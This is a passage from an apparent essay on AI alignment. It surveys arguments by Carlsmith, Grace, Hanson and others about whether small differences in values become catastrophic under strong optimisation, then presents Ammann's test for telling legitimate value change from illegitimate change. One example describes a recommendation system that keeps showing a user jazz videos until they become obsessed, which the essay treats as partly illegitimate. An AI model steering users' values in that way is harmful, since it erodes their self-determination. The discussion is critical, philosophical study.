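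In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument behind this. Two similar sets of values may agree about the limited range of situations people know. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger range, where they may disagree. The best outcome by one set of values could then be no better than a random outcome by the other. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, since it needs an account of when and why the two sets would disagree.

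Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Deleting consciousness from a description of human values changes only a few words, but it removes something almost everyone cares about. Someone who wanted 5% more music and 5% less poetry would also differ slightly from Maria, and she could probably live happily in his ideal world.

The argument may also prove too much, because people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with living in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning a future run by them might be worthless to Carlsmith. Reading a book changes a person's values a little, so even Maria's future self might be a danger to her. Carlsmith doesn't accept these conclusions, and he thinks many people would create a far better future than a machine that only maximised paperclips. But he thinks anyone who uses the fragility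 of value to argue for AI alignment has to explain why it doesn't apply between humans.

Bentham's Bulldog compares two views about which populations are best. One adds up everyone's welfare. The other counts a new life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Consider a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and ten billion with a welfare of 50 each. The first view prefers the trillion, by 1,000 billion to 500 billion. If the second view subtracts a threshold of 2 from each life, it prefers the ten billion, by 480 billion to −1,000 billion. People who hold these views can agree about nearly every decision in ordinary life and still consider each other's ideal future a terrible waste or worse.

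Hanson makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He reads it as arguing that we can predict very little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and that few of the things it might want would have any value. He replies that the same argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He also doubts that we can predict so little from training.

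A commenter, Falk Lieder, agreed that some of these surprises were predictable. Evolution gave humans a rough detector for sugar, so we should expect them to like sweeteners that trigger it. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries in this way. If Lieder is right, designers could anticipate some of the ways an AI system's values would differ from ours and correct for them.

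Small differences also matter less if the optimiser cares even slightly about what other people want. A system that controlled the resources of a galaxy could use a negligible share of them to give every father on Earth a home near his daughter. This helps people who need only a fixed amount of resources to get what they want. It does little for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, because he would regard the rest of the galaxy as wasted.

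Fragility is therefore best treated as a possibility that becomes more serious as optimisation gets stronger. The examples give good reason to expect some small differences would become very harmful, but not that all of them would.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Armstrong's measure depends only on the result of a change in values. Nora Ammann looks instead at how the change came about. Her paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* distinguishes legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. She has developed the idea in a series of essays with three examples about jazz.

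Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz, which uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love jazz too. Finley has no interest in jazz, but a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it until they are obsessed. The outcome is much the same each time, but most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's. Ammann regards Finley's as a mixture of the two.

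She suggests that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. The cult made it very hard for Elsa to stop, and the videos may have weakened Finley's ability to notice what was happening.

This account is easier to apply than the reflection baseline, because nobody has to work out what Maria would want after years of ideal thought. An inspector could check whether her assistant told her what it was doing and let her switch it off. The account also explains what is wrong with some forms of lock-in. Someone who prevented Daniel from ever learning to love jazz would be blocking a legitimate change.

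Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some good changes. If pressing a button would turn everyone against war, she would not allow it unless the button somehow gave each person a real say. She thinks this loss is justified because giving up on legitimacy risks much worse results.

One reader objected that people sometimes have good reason to enter a process they cannot stop halfway, such as crossing a rope bridge where stopping is dangerous. The person might endorse the whole crossing beforehand and afterwards. Ammann saw the appeal, but she doubted that we can know what an idealised version of someone would accept, or that there is only one such version. Another reader pointed out that much past change fails the test, since rulers have stirred up nationalism for their own ends and employers have taught people to prize their careers. Ammann agreed that nobody can judge influence from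 a position outside all influence.

Her account fits changes within a person better than changes between generations. She names parenting and education as cases that still need work, and embryo editing would be a harder case. A child whose parents chose genes to make the child less attached to them had no chance to slow or stop the change, but neither did a child who inherited a temperament by luck.

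Competition is an even harder case. When a value dies out because the people who hold it have fewer children, nobody's values change, so there is no process to call illegitimate, even if almost everyone would have wanted a different result.
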